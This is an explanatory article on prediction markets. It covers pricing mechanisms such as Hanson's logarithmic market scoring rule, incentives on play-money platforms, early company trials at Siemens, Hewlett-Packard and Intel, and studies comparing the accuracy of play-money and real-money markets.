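# How corporate and play-money prediction markets fared as institutions

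## What a prediction market is and how one can run on play money

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The simplest is the yes/no contract, which pays a fixed amount if the event happens and nothing if it does not. People buy the contract when they think its price is too low and sell it when they think the price is too high, and the price can be read as a forecast. If the contract pays one point, a price of 0.70 implies a chance of about 70%.

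The best-known early prediction market, the Iowa Electronic Markets, has let people trade on US presidential elections since the 1980s. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson cited a count in which the Iowa prices came closer to the result than major opinion polls of the same date in 451 of 596 comparisons. Results like these made companies curious about prediction markets. Hanson also thought that anti-gambling laws were probably the main obstacle to real-money markets of this kind, and many organisations have avoided the problem by using play money, which the platform issues and nobody can cash in.

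### Why a price can stand for a probability

Suppose a contract pays one point if a company finishes its new billing system by 30 June, and it trades at 0.54. An employee who puts the chance at 70% expects to get back 0.70 for every 0.54 she spends, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A colleague who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain by selling. The price settles where the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell.

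That balance depends not only on traders' beliefs but also on how much each has to spend and is willing to risk, so the price is not automatically the average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed a market in which traders care only about expected winnings, so each stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks favourable. The price then settles where it equals the share of money held by people who think the event is likelier than the price implies. At 0.70, traders with 70% of the money believe the chance is above 70%, but the price would be the same whether they thought it was 71% or 99%. Manski showed that a price π is consistent with any average belief between π² and 2π − π², which for 0.70 is a range of 0.49 to 0.91.

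Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people seldom bet everything they have on a small disagreement. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution about risk, each stakes more the further the price is from their belief, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With other degrees of caution, and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within about one point of the average belief. The gap was smallest between 0.20 and 0.80 and grew towards 0 and 1.

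These results are compatible, since Manski's bounds describe worst cases and the reply concerns likely ones. Play money weakens the reply somewhat, because traders who can lose only points have less reason to be cautious, and a trader who bets a whole balance behaves as Manski's model assumes. It seems fair to read a play-money price as a rough average of opinion, and to put less weight on the difference between 0.02 and 0.06 than on the difference between 0.40 and 0.60.

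### Matching traders with each other, or with a program

Companies have mostly used one of two trading mechanisms. One is the continuous double auction, which stock exchanges use and Google chose for its first market. Traders deal with each other by posting bids (prices at which they will buy) or asks (prices at which they will sell), and a trade happens when someone accepts a posted offer.

A double auction works well with many traders, but with thirty participants the highest bid on the billing system might be 0.45 and the lowest ask 0.75, which leaves no obvious price and little reason to trade. Berg and Proebsting, who ran many markets inside Microsoft, found in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009) that such gaps often put people off, as did having to deal with bids and asks at all. Hanson described the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and all the others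 know that they know nothing. Nobody will trade with that person, so the market never picks up the information. One trader's winnings in a double auction are also another's losses, so a careful trader has to wonder what the person on the other side knows.

Hanson's remedy is a market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, so a trader needs no partner. It grew out of scoring rules, an older way of questioning a single expert. A scoring rule pays the expert according to the probability she stated and what then happened. Under a proper scoring rule, she expects to earn the most by stating what she really believes. The logarithmic rule pays a constant plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and b sets the size of the stakes. Hanson's version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, lets people take turns. Anyone may replace the current probability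 with a new one, and then receives the payment for the new probability and covers the payment owed on the old one. The trader's profit is b × ln(new/old), which is positive if the trader raised the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Most people would sooner buy shares than edit a probability, and the rule has an exact equivalent in shares, which Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, set out. Let q_i be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold. The program keeps a running total of what traders have paid,

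C(q) = b ln( Σ exp(q_i / b) )

and charges each buyer the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of one more tiny share of outcome i is

price_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b)

so the prices of all the outcomes always add up to one. (A trader who wants to bet against an outcome can simply buy the others.)

Take a yes/no question with b = 100 and no shares sold, which puts both prices at 0.50. An employee who believes the chance is 70% starts buying "yes". Every share makes the next one dearer, and after 84.7 shares the price has reached 0.70. The shares cost her 51.1 points, or about 0.60 each. If the event happens she receives 84.7 points and is 33.6 ahead; if it does not, she has lost the 51.1. She does best by stopping exactly at her own belief:

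| She moves the price from 0.50 to | Shares bought | Cost | Profit if yes | Expected profit if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |

The market's sponsor supplies the points she expects to win, so even a lone, well-informed trader has a reason to take part. Each trader pays off the one before, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade in between. In the worst case, traders push the winning side's price to 1 and the sponsor loses b × ln(2), here 69.3 points. With n outcomes starting at equal prices, the limit is b × ln(n).

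The setting b is hard to choose. It governs liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price far. With b = 10, the move from 0.50 to 0.70 would have cost 5.1 points, and any one trader could have made it. With b = 1,000 it would have cost 511, and a small staff might hardly move the price. Chen and Pennock called the choice "more art than science". As a rule of thumb, Berg and Proebsting suggested deciding how large a bet should push a price to 0.99 and working backwards to b. If that bet is 1,000 points on a yes/no question, b is about 256. They admitted that the right size is hard to estimate for a new market, because nobody yet knows how many people will take part.

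Somebody also has to choose the starting price. If few people trade, the final price may stay close to it, and if the starting price is clearly wrong, the first person to log in makes an easy profit, which annoys the other traders. Even so, by 2010 the logarithmic rule had become the usual choice for automated markets. The software firms Inkling Markets and Consensus Point used it, as did Yahoo and Microsoft, and Ford ran its markets on Inkling's software.

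### Making points worth winning

Play-money points can't buy anything, so operators need another way to motivate traders. They commonly give everyone the same number of points, then let people turn their final balances into tickets for a raffle with a modest prize, publish a leaderboard, or do both. Google, for instance, issued equal balances each quarter and drew prizes by raffle.

Giving every trader the same starting balance affects the forecast as well as fairness. Traders with more points have more influence on the price, so equal balances let every opinion carry the same weight on the first day. As trading goes on, points move to those who have been right, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz noted that a wealth-weighted price may therefore predict better than an unweighted average. An operator who resets balances every quarter loses some of that benefit but gives newcomers and losing traders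 a reason to come back.

The raffle may reward a poor forecaster, but it produces better forecasts than a prize for whoever finishes with the most points. Suppose a hundred traders have 1,000 points each, and a contract trades at 0.05 on an event whose true chance is 4%. A trader who puts her whole balance on it has a 4% chance of ending with 20,000 points and otherwise ends with nothing, so she finishes with 800 on average. With one raffle ticket per point, she expects to lose a fifth of her tickets and has no reason to buy. With a single prize for the top trader, she has about a 1% chance of winning if she trades sensibly without special knowledge, but about a 4% chance if she gambles, because 20,000 points will probably win. She and others therefore buy, which pushes the price of an unlikely event above its true chance.

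Economists call the raffle's incentives linear because each extra point is worth the same as the last, whereas with a top prize only the last few points needed to win matter. A leaderboard is a mild top prize, with prestige in place of money. But when Berg and Proebsting used raffles at Microsoft, they found that traders grew frustrated when people with small balances won. They compromised by offering a large prize by lottery and a smaller one for the best trader. They also began to reward people just for visiting the site, because trading jumped after each reminder e-mail and then died away.

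### Measuring a forecast

In a prediction poll, a crowd forecasts without trading. People state their probabilities directly, and the platform combines and scores them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a large experiment comparing polls with markets, shows how close the two are in practice. It covered 261 geopolitical events and more than 2,400 people, who were randomly assigned either to markets and ranked by earnings, or to polls and ranked by accuracy score.

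That score was the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors add up the gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

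The Brier score differs from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose seven of ten projects finish on time. Anna gives every project a 70% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a manager tell which three will be late. Her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gives 90% to eight projects, seven of which finish on time, and 10% to the other two, which do not. His score is (7 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. Ben's calibration is a little off, but his Brier score is lower, and therefore better, because he gave high probabilities to the projects that finished on time and low ones to two of the three that didn't.

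Calibration can also vary within a single exchange. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money exchanges, and found that political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a chance of roughly 83%. Weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents on the dollar, but gained 4.1 cents when they grouped related contracts by event and counted each event equally. Whether a market appears well calibrated may thus depend on the method of averaging.

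For quantities such as car sales, the usual measure of forecast error is mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and actual value. If the forecasts are 1,000 and 1,200 cars and actual sales are 1,100 and 1,150, the errors are 100 and 50, and the mean squared error is (10,000 + 2,500) / 2 = 6,250. Because the errors are squared, a 25% lower mean squared error means a typical error only about 13% smaller.

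### What companies hoped to learn, and how to judge the result

An internal market can appeal to a firm more than a consultant's forecasts because employees know things that do not reach senior management. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) traced much of the interest in these markets to the hope of bringing out information that office politics had suppressed. The engineer on the billing system, for example, may know that the 30 June deadline is hopeless, and may also have seen colleagues suffer for saying so in meetings. In a market, the engineer can trade on that knowledge without raising it in a meeting or memo, and profits from being right.

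They also listed reasons for doubt. Secrecy limits who may trade, which leaves the market thin. Staff may bid up their own projects to impress management, or may sincerely overrate an employer they chose. On a public exchange, outsiders can profit by trading against such errors, which shrinks them, but a company market usually has no outsiders.

Judging whether a market overcame these handicaps requires comparing the accuracy of its price with that of the official forecast available on the same date, or at least with that of a simple guess. Accuracy statistics do not show whether anyone acted on the price. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, in a 2021 report for the lending company Upstart, pointed out that a forecast that changes no decision is normally worth next to nothing, however accurate it is. Evidence that a price was used would be a plan that somebody changed because of it.

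To last, a market needs someone to write the contracts, handle each resolution (the ruling on how a question came out, which decides who gets paid) and keep colleagues interested after the novelty wears off. A market may close because the one employee who did all this took another job, even if its forecasts were accurate, and people may keep a mediocre market running for years because they enjoy it.

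## The first company markets: Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and Intel

The earliest company prediction market on record ran at Project Xanadu, a software firm building something of a rival to what became the World Wide Web. Hanson, who consulted for the firm, described the market in *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. In April 1989 a controversy broke out over cold fusion, a claimed way to get nuclear energy at room temperature. Hanson let employees and consultants bet on whether a device smaller than a litre would, by January 1991, produce at least a watt more than it consumed. Eighteen people took part, using a paper market maker pinned to the common room wall, where everyone could see each other's stakes.

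The price had drifted down to 7% by May 1990, when a question closer to the firm's business replaced it on the wall. The new question was whether Xanadu would deliver its product before Deng Xiaoping, the ageing leader of China, died, and it opened at around 70%. Marc Stiegler, the manager, had thought of it to keep his staff mindful of the risk of late delivery. Trading continued until 1992, when the parent company, Autodesk, withdrew its support. Xanadu had still not delivered when Deng died in 1997.

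A former employee, commenting on Hanson's post, recalled that all the active traders were software developers. They could follow the progress of the code and the handful of test customers but saw little of what went on at Autodesk, whose reorganisation shut Xanadu down. Dan Schwarz, who later built a market at Google, called Xanadu's "probably the first" of its kind in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Xanadu's experience shows that a manager could want such a market and that staff would use it. The market is nearly worthless as a test of accuracy because it amounted to one question about the company, and nobody compared the price with any other forecast.

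### A software deadline at Siemens

Siemens in Austria ran the first trial that compared a market with a company's own planning methods. Ortner, who described it in 1998, had employees trade on whether a software project would meet its deadline. The planning tools indicated that it could, but according to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, the market implied that Siemens would definitely miss the deadline, which it did.

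The Siemens market used real money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported that Siemens and Hewlett-Packard each had between 20 and 60 traders, and that the firms subsidised trading by either giving people a starting portfolio or matching their deposits. Hewlett-Packard gave out portfolios, so Siemens presumably matched deposits, in which case its traders had some of their own money at risk.

The gain over the official forecast can't be expressed as a percentage because there was only one project and one deadline. Anyone who assumed that software usually comes in late would also have been right, and a single outcome can't separate that rule of thumb from real insight among the staff. The case is interesting because the employees disagreed with the official forecast, evidently because they knew, or at least suspected, something that the plan left out. It is not clear whether Siemens ever ran another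 market. When Yagudin and colleagues listed the companies that had used them, Ortner's trial was their only evidence for Siemens.

### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had shown in laboratory experiments that markets can pool scattered pieces of information. In 1996 he and Kay-Yut Chen of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, began testing this on the company's own forecasts. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) reports twelve markets run between October 1996 and May 1999. Eleven concerned monthly sales of particular products, and one concerned the size of the staff profit-sharing bonus.

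Chen and Plott chose traders who might have relevant information. Typically, 20 to 30 people from marketing and finance signed up, and they knew different things about big customers, pricing and competitors. Chen and Plott also added about five people from HP Labs who knew little or nothing about the product, because laboratory work had suggested that a few uninformed traders add liquidity and help interpret other people's trades. The number who actually traded ranged from 7 to 26. Each received 15 to 20 minutes of individual instruction.

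For each forecast, the organisers divided the range of possible sales into eight to ten intervals and opened a separate contract on each. The contract on the interval containing the actual figure paid $1 a share, and the others paid nothing. A single contract paying in proportion to sales would have been simpler, but it had pooled information less well in laboratory experiments. Trading ran for a week as a double auction on a website at Caltech. The market opened only at lunchtime and from late afternoon until morning, because management didn't want people trading in working hours. Hewlett-Packard was also uneasy about staff losing money, so it gave every trader some cash and shares to start with, which they could use to win real money.

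To forecast sales, Chen and Plott first scaled down the contract prices, because they added up to more than $1 in all twelve markets. For example, if the contracts on 100–200, 200–300 and 300–400 units trade at $0.22, $0.55 and $0.33, dividing each price by their sum of $1.10 gives probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Weighting the midpoint of each interval by its probability gives a forecast of 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 250 + 0.3 × 350 = 260 units. Chen and Plott used average prices over the later trades, most often the last half.

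Official forecasts existed for eight of the twelve events:

| Product, month of trading | Traders | Official forecast | Market forecast | Actual sales | Official error | Market error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Nov 1996 | 26 | 249 | 230 | 220 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B, Jan 1997 | 20 | 1,838 | 1,794 | 1,152 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 21 | 1,681 | 1,690 | 1,840 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| D, May 1997 | 21 | 1,501 | 1,512 | 2,210 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
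| B, May 1997 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 128 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| C, June 1997 | 24 | 2,084 | 1,861 | 2,002 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 24 | 1,786 | 1,746 | 1,788 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 24 | 119 | 125 | 166 | 28.3% | 24.9% |

The market's forecast was closer than the official one in six cases out of eight. This is weak evidence that the market was better, because two equally good forecasts would give the market at least six wins about one time in seven. Two of the wins were also close to ties, since the market's May 1997 forecasts for products C and D were within 1% of the official ones. The average error was 22.0% for the official forecasts and 19.8% for the market, about a tenth lower.

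The size of the gain also depends on how the top interval in each market is treated, since it had no upper limit and therefore no midpoint. Chen and Plott first left it out, as in the table, and then put all its probability at its lower edge, which cuts the market's average error to 18.4%. They called the result robust to such choices, and the market does have the smaller error either way. But in their statistical test, the probability that luck alone would produce such a gap is 7–8% under the first method and 2–3% under the second, so only the second result meets the usual 5% threshold.

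Two of the eight forecasts, A in November and B in January, looked only one month ahead, and Chen and Plott noted that forecasts less than three months ahead are typically not valuable to the business. For the six that looked a quarter ahead, the official forecasts had an average error of 17.2%, compared with 16.4% or 14.0% for the market, depending again on the top interval.

Chen and Plott's second test looks much stronger. For each event, they checked whether actual sales fell on the side of the official forecast where the market had put more probability. Sales did so in all eight events, which would happen by luck once in 256 tries. One of the eight is weak evidence, though. In June, sales of product D beat the official forecast by 2 units in 1,788. The market had put slightly more than half its probability above the official forecast, so this counts as a correct call, even though the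 market's average forecast was 40 units below the official one.

A bigger worry is that the eight events came from only four trading sessions, with three products each in May and June 1997. In May all three products outsold both the official forecast and the market's, as one would expect if something had raised demand for all of them. If sales of the products in a session tend to rise and fall together, the perfect record is closer to four successes in four, which luck would produce one time in 16. That is still encouraging, but a sensible manager would have wanted more evidence.

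Chen and Plott also checked calibration by finding where each actual outcome fell in the market's probability distribution. In a well-calibrated market these positions are spread evenly, and a standard test found no evidence of an uneven spread. But with twelve outcomes, the test could have detected only severe miscalibration.

The last three markets, on products F, G and H in the spring of 1999, had no official forecast for comparison. They had only 12, 12 and 7 traders. All three produced forecasts of about 15 units, and actual sales were 30, 10 and 17. The few traders seem to have had little information.

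Chen and Plott mentioned anecdotal evidence that market activity had influenced the official forecasts more than once. If so, the comparison may understate the market's advantage, because the official forecasts already included some of the market's information. Hewlett-Packard also used the official forecast to set sales quotas and pay, and divisions coordinated on the assumption that they would meet it, so the company could not simply replace it with a more accurate number.

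### What Hewlett-Packard did next

Yagudin and colleagues wrote that Hewlett-Packard's use of prediction markets seems to have ended with the Caltech collaboration. The company was still using them several years later, although the sales markets that Chen and Plott described, the last of which ran in May 1999, may have ended with the collaboration.

Chen and his HP Labs colleagues Leslie Fine and Bernardo Huberman looked for a method that would work with a handful of people, the level towards which participation in the sales markets had been falling. In *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* (2001), they used a small market mainly to learn each person's attitude to risk, then corrected for it when combining the individuals' predictions. In their experiments, this method predicted far better than the market's prices or the best single participant. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases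 in Information-Aggregation Mechanisms* (2004) dealt with information that everyone shares. If five colleagues all expect strong sales because they read the same press report, a formula that treats their predictions as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of the combined forecast. Chen, Fine and Huberman added a second stage, a coordination game, to find out what people thought was common knowledge and adjust for it.

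In April 2008, Lohr's New York Times article *Betting to Improve the Odds* named Hewlett-Packard among the companies using prediction markets. According to Glenbrook's *Prediction Markets Improve Forecasting and Risk Management*, a summary of that article, a group in the purchasing unit had started about a year earlier to run markets on the price of computer memory chips three and six months ahead. Huberman said that these markets were up to 70% more accurate than the company's traditional forecasting models. That figure is the best case and came from someone with a stake in the method, so it is hard to compare with the 10–16% reduction in error from the 1990s. He also said that better forecasts could help with purchasing and pricing, which is not a claim that they had done so.

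Trading at Hewlett-Packard went on until at least 2008, but it is unclear when it stopped. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) reported that by December 2010 Fine had left HP Labs, after more than a decade of studying prediction markets there, and was working for Crowdcast, which sold such markets to other companies.

### Intel's betting pool

Plott also took part in the Intel trial, with Benjamin Gillen and Matthew Shum. Jay Hopman of Intel described the problem the trial was meant to address in the company's technical journal in May 2007, in an article that Midas Oracle's *Intel Business Case* excerpted at length. What customers told Intel about their plans often became biased as it passed through sales, marketing and business planning, which left the company with too much stock or too little. In 2005 Intel began work with academic partners on a system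 in which product and market experts would forecast anonymously and earn rewards for being right.

The design borrows from pari-mutuel betting, used at racetracks, in which all bets go into one pool that the winners share. Like Hewlett-Packard's, it divides the range of possible sales into intervals. Participants put tickets on the intervals they think likely instead of trading with each other, and they can see how the group's tickets are spread. When the actual figure arrives, people with tickets on the right interval share the prize in proportion to how many they hold. Each interval's share of all the tickets can be read as its probability.

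A pool with a $500 prize and 1,000 tickets shows why that reading makes sense. Suppose 400 tickets are on sales of 90,000–100,000 units and 100 are on sales of 100,000–110,000, and an analyst thinks these intervals have chances of 40% and 25%. A ticket on the lower interval is worth 0.40 × $500 / 400 = $0.50 to her. A ticket on the higher interval is worth 0.25 × $500 / 100 = $1.25, because fewer tickets would share the prize. She therefore puts her next tickets on the higher interval, even though she considers it less likely. Each ticket she adds lowers the value of the others there, and the bargain disappears once the interval holds about a quarter of all tickets. In general, a ticket on interval i is worth p_i × V / T_i, where p_i is the interval's probability, V the prize and T_i the number of tickets already on it. When no interval is a bargain, this value is the same for all of them,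 so T_i is proportional to p_i.

A pool avoids two of Hewlett-Packard's difficulties. Nobody has to find a trading partner, and the shares always add up to 100%. But informed people gain by waiting until the last minute, so that others can't copy them. A designer can discourage this, for example by raising ticket prices over time. Gillen, Plott and Shum wrote that incentives in their version favoured timely disclosure.

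This is a borderline case of a prediction market. Some practitioners complained in 2007 that it was not one, since nobody was trading, and compared it to a survey. But a ticket, like a contract, pays out according to a future event, and people with more confidence can stake more on it.

After about 18 months of pilots, Hopman reported that the pool's forecasts were at least as good as the official ones and had up to 20% less error. In the longest run, six of eight forecasts fell within 2.7% of actual sales. But the official forecasts were already only a few per cent out. If an official forecast misses by 3%, 20% less error would reduce the miss to 2.4%. That may be worth money at Intel's scale, but it is hard to detect in eight forecasts. Hopman acknowledged that the two sets of forecasts were not independent. Hanson, commenting on the extracts, asked how many markets there had been and whether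 each side could see the other's numbers.

In a 2013 working paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, Gillen, Plott and Shum found the pool more accurate than the official forecast 59% of the time. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of forecasts compared. With about 50, a forecaster no better than its rival would do that well by luck roughly one time in eight, close to the figure for Hewlett-Packard's six out of eight. With 200, it would happen less than one time in a hundred. Both probabilities are too low if the pool's results for a product tended to carry over from one period to the next. Counting wins also ignores the size of the errors, so a forecast that was slightly more accurate 59 times in 100 and much less accurate the other 41 would be the worse one to rely on.

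The study was published in the Journal of Political Economy as *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), with the word "often" in place of the 59% in its abstract. The forecasts did best at short horizons and for direct sales channels. This is plausible because people who deal directly with customers probably know much more about next month's orders than next year's. These small gains are consistent with the larger study of Google, Ford and Koch Industries, where the markets cut mean squared error by at most a quarter.

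Intel went further than Siemens or Hewlett-Packard by building the pool into its regular short-term forecasting. Hopman thought most company markets remained experiments, largely separate from the forecasts that firms actually used. He proposed starting small, running alongside the existing process and expanding if the results held up, and he called expansion at Intel a "natural and expected outcome". Managers and prospective participants worried about incentives, groupthink and anonymity. Hopman reported with some amusement that everyone knew the names of participants and winners, although Intel never published them.

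It is hard to establish whether the expansion happened. Gillen, Plott and Shum called the trial "long-running", and it had run for about a year and a half by May 2007. It is unclear when Intel stopped using the pool, or whether its planners ever changed a production decision because of it.

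## Does play money predict as well as real money?

Traders at Siemens and Hewlett-Packard could win real money, but most later companies used points. Many economists assumed that points would make the forecasts less accurate, since people with nothing to lose have little reason to think hard.

### What each currency rewards

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) laid out the arguments on both sides in *Prediction Markets*. A market gives people a reason to reveal what they believe and to look for information, and it combines their opinions into a price. Real money probably gives them a stronger reason to look for information. Somebody who stands to make $10,000 by predicting a drug trial correctly may spend a week reading about the drug. People are also likely to stake more on the predictions they feel surest about, so the price reflects their confidence.

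Play money may be better than real money at combining opinions. On a real-money exchange, a trader's influence depends on how much money he can afford to bet, which may come from an inheritance or a skill unrelated to prediction. On a play-money exchange where everyone starts with the same balance, traders can gain points, and therefore influence, only by predicting well.

How well play money weeds out bad forecasters depends on the site's rules. NewsFutures, a play-money site, gave more points to anyone whose balance fell too low, so bad forecasters could keep trading indefinitely, whereas losers on a real-money exchange eventually run out of cash. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, therefore suggested that real money, not play money, is better at weeding out bad forecasters.

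### A season of American football

The first direct test began when Emile Servan-Schreiber, co-founder of the play-money market NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers on a Washington Post forum to bet that real-money markets would predict better. Wolfers bet a bottle of California wine against a French one, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalled in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*.

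Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared the play-money exchange NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange in Ireland that catered to Americans, on 208 National Football League games between September and December 2003. They used the last price before noon on game day, usually several hours before kick-off. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, out of some 11,000 active members. TradeSports did not publish the number of traders, but an average of $7,530 changed hands per contract, which suggests a crowd of similar size. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games.

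| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of the contestants' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 | |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% | |
| Contest rank after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th | 39th |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so professional football is hard to predict and all three forecasts scored close together. The test might therefore have been too weak to find a difference. To check, the four researchers randomly swapped the predictions of the two forecasters being compared 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled gap was smaller than the real one. This method detected NewsFutures' lead of only 0.008 over the contestants' average with 99% confidence, but it did not detect a difference between the two markets. It would probably have detected an advantage for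 real money as large as the markets' lead over the contestants.

Another check in the study gave real money a slight edge. A trader who bought or sold on NewsFutures whenever its price differed from the TradeSports price would have earned 8.0%, while one who traded on TradeSports using NewsFutures prices would have earned 4.8%. These returns are hypothetical, because nobody recorded whether those trades were available. Since both are positive, an average of the two prices would probably have predicted better than either alone.

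Servan-Schreiber won the wine, but football is a favourable setting for play money. Newspapers and bookmakers have already done much of the research by noon on game day, and fans have little reason to hide their opinions. Traders are left mostly with weighing opinions, which play-money markets are supposed to do well. The two sites' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues inferred from this that traders were not simply copying the bookmakers. But two crowds could loosely follow the same odds and still differ by that much.

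### Share prices and films

Rosenbloom and Notz found no significant difference in accuracy between real-money and play-money markets for baseball, basketball and hockey. Real-money markets were significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day, and on a small mixed set of events that included tennis, golf and politics. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008) report these results in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*.

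Their main explanation was that anyone can look up the odds on a basketball game, so both kinds of trader start from the same information. For other events, published odds are harder to find, and people who know something trade where they can earn real money. This makes sense for the Dow, since a person who can predict share prices can make money from that skill. It fits tennis and golf less well, because bookmakers publish odds on those too. The mixed set has so few events that it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the result is due to chance.

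Gruca and colleagues tested the same idea on films. For play money, they used the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a game with more than 1.5 million registered players, each of whom started with two million fictional dollars. A share in a film paid one fictional dollar for every million real dollars the film took at the US box office in its first four weekends, so a price of 75 was a forecast of $75 million. For real money, they used the Iowa Electronic Markets, which offered contracts on four to six ranges of box-office takings for each film. They fitted a bell curve to the contract prices and used its mean as the forecast.

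The comparison covered play-money and real-money prices the night before release for 19 films between 1998 and 2007. The error, measured as the gap between forecast and actual takings divided by the average of the two, was 0.31 for play money and 0.41 for real money. On a film that took $100 million, those errors correspond to forecasts of about $73 million and $66 million. Luck would produce a difference that large about one time in 15, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the result doesn't suggest that real money predicts better.

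However, the two markets were far from independent. Their errors had a correlation of 0.93, and both predicted roughly $48 million for *The Matrix*, which took $117 million. The Iowa traders could look up the Hollywood price at any time. An earlier study, *The Effect of Electronic Markets on Forecasts of New Product Success* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2003), found that the Iowa prices predicted only as well as the Hollywood price.

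In about half of the Iowa markets, the "real money" also came from the organisers, who gave every trader a $5 or $10 account. These traders were all business students, and they had to make at least two trades as coursework. Gruca and colleagues suspected that the students traded more freely with this money than they would have with their own. This makes the study a poor test of commercial exchanges but quite a good guide for companies, because a firm that runs a cash market will usually give traders their stakes, as Hewlett-Packard did.

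Play-money markets should become more accurate with age if points keep flowing to the best forecasters. For more than 500 films released between 1999 and 2002, the Hollywood Stock Exchange's average error in predicting opening weekends fell from 0.37 in the first year to 0.30 in the second, then rose to 0.33 in the third and 0.36 in the fourth. Over roughly the same period, the number of registered players grew from 350,000 to more than a million. Each new player started with a fresh stake and no track record, which may have diluted the influence of experienced players.

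### One site, two currencies

Tests that compare two websites mix the effect of money with other differences between the sites, such as contract wording or the kind of person who joins. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) avoided much of this problem by using iPredict, a site that ran both real-money and play-money contracts. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

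The reversal suggests that the play-money contracts covered easier questions, which hid the weakness of their prices. Any comparison in which the two sides forecast different things is therefore suspect. The size of the real-money advantage is harder to judge, because thousands of trades on one event share one outcome. They provide far less independent evidence than their number implies, and a statistical test that ignored this would produce significant results too easily.

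### Asking people instead

If people can predict well without money at stake, perhaps they can also do so without trading. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, ran play-money markets and prediction polls side by side. Active forecasters in both received a gift certificate of about $250 regardless of their accuracy, and competed for a place on a leaderboard or an invitation to join the "superforecasters", the top 2%.

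*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that the market's price was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. However, team polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers combined the forecasts with a statistical formula. Their advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. The analysis left out the superforecasters, so the result did not depend on a few top performers, as lead author Pavel Atanasov explained in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

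*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) removed the remaining differences between the two crowds by using one crowd. Its 535 participants traded on 113 geopolitical questions and had to state a probability before each order. The market prices and the stated probabilities therefore gave two forecasts from the same people, who had seen the same information at the same moment.

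The formula for combining the stated probabilities kept only the most recent fifth, since old opinions go out of date, and gave more weight to people with a good record. It then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, so that an average of 70% became about 84%. The average would otherwise be too cautious, because each person knows only part of the story and hedges. The scores below are on the doubled Brier scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.50.

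| Forecast | Brier score (doubled scale) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent fifth only | 0.249 |
| With weights for past accuracy as well | 0.217 |
| With the push towards 0 or 1 as well | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and full formula | 0.210 |

The full formula's lead over the price could easily be luck, but the average of the two forecasts was significantly better than the price, and better on 85% of the questions. People evidently knew things that their trades did not convey. Stated probabilities helped most when an outcome was months away or the gap between bids and asks was wide. Just before a question closed, the price was the better forecast.

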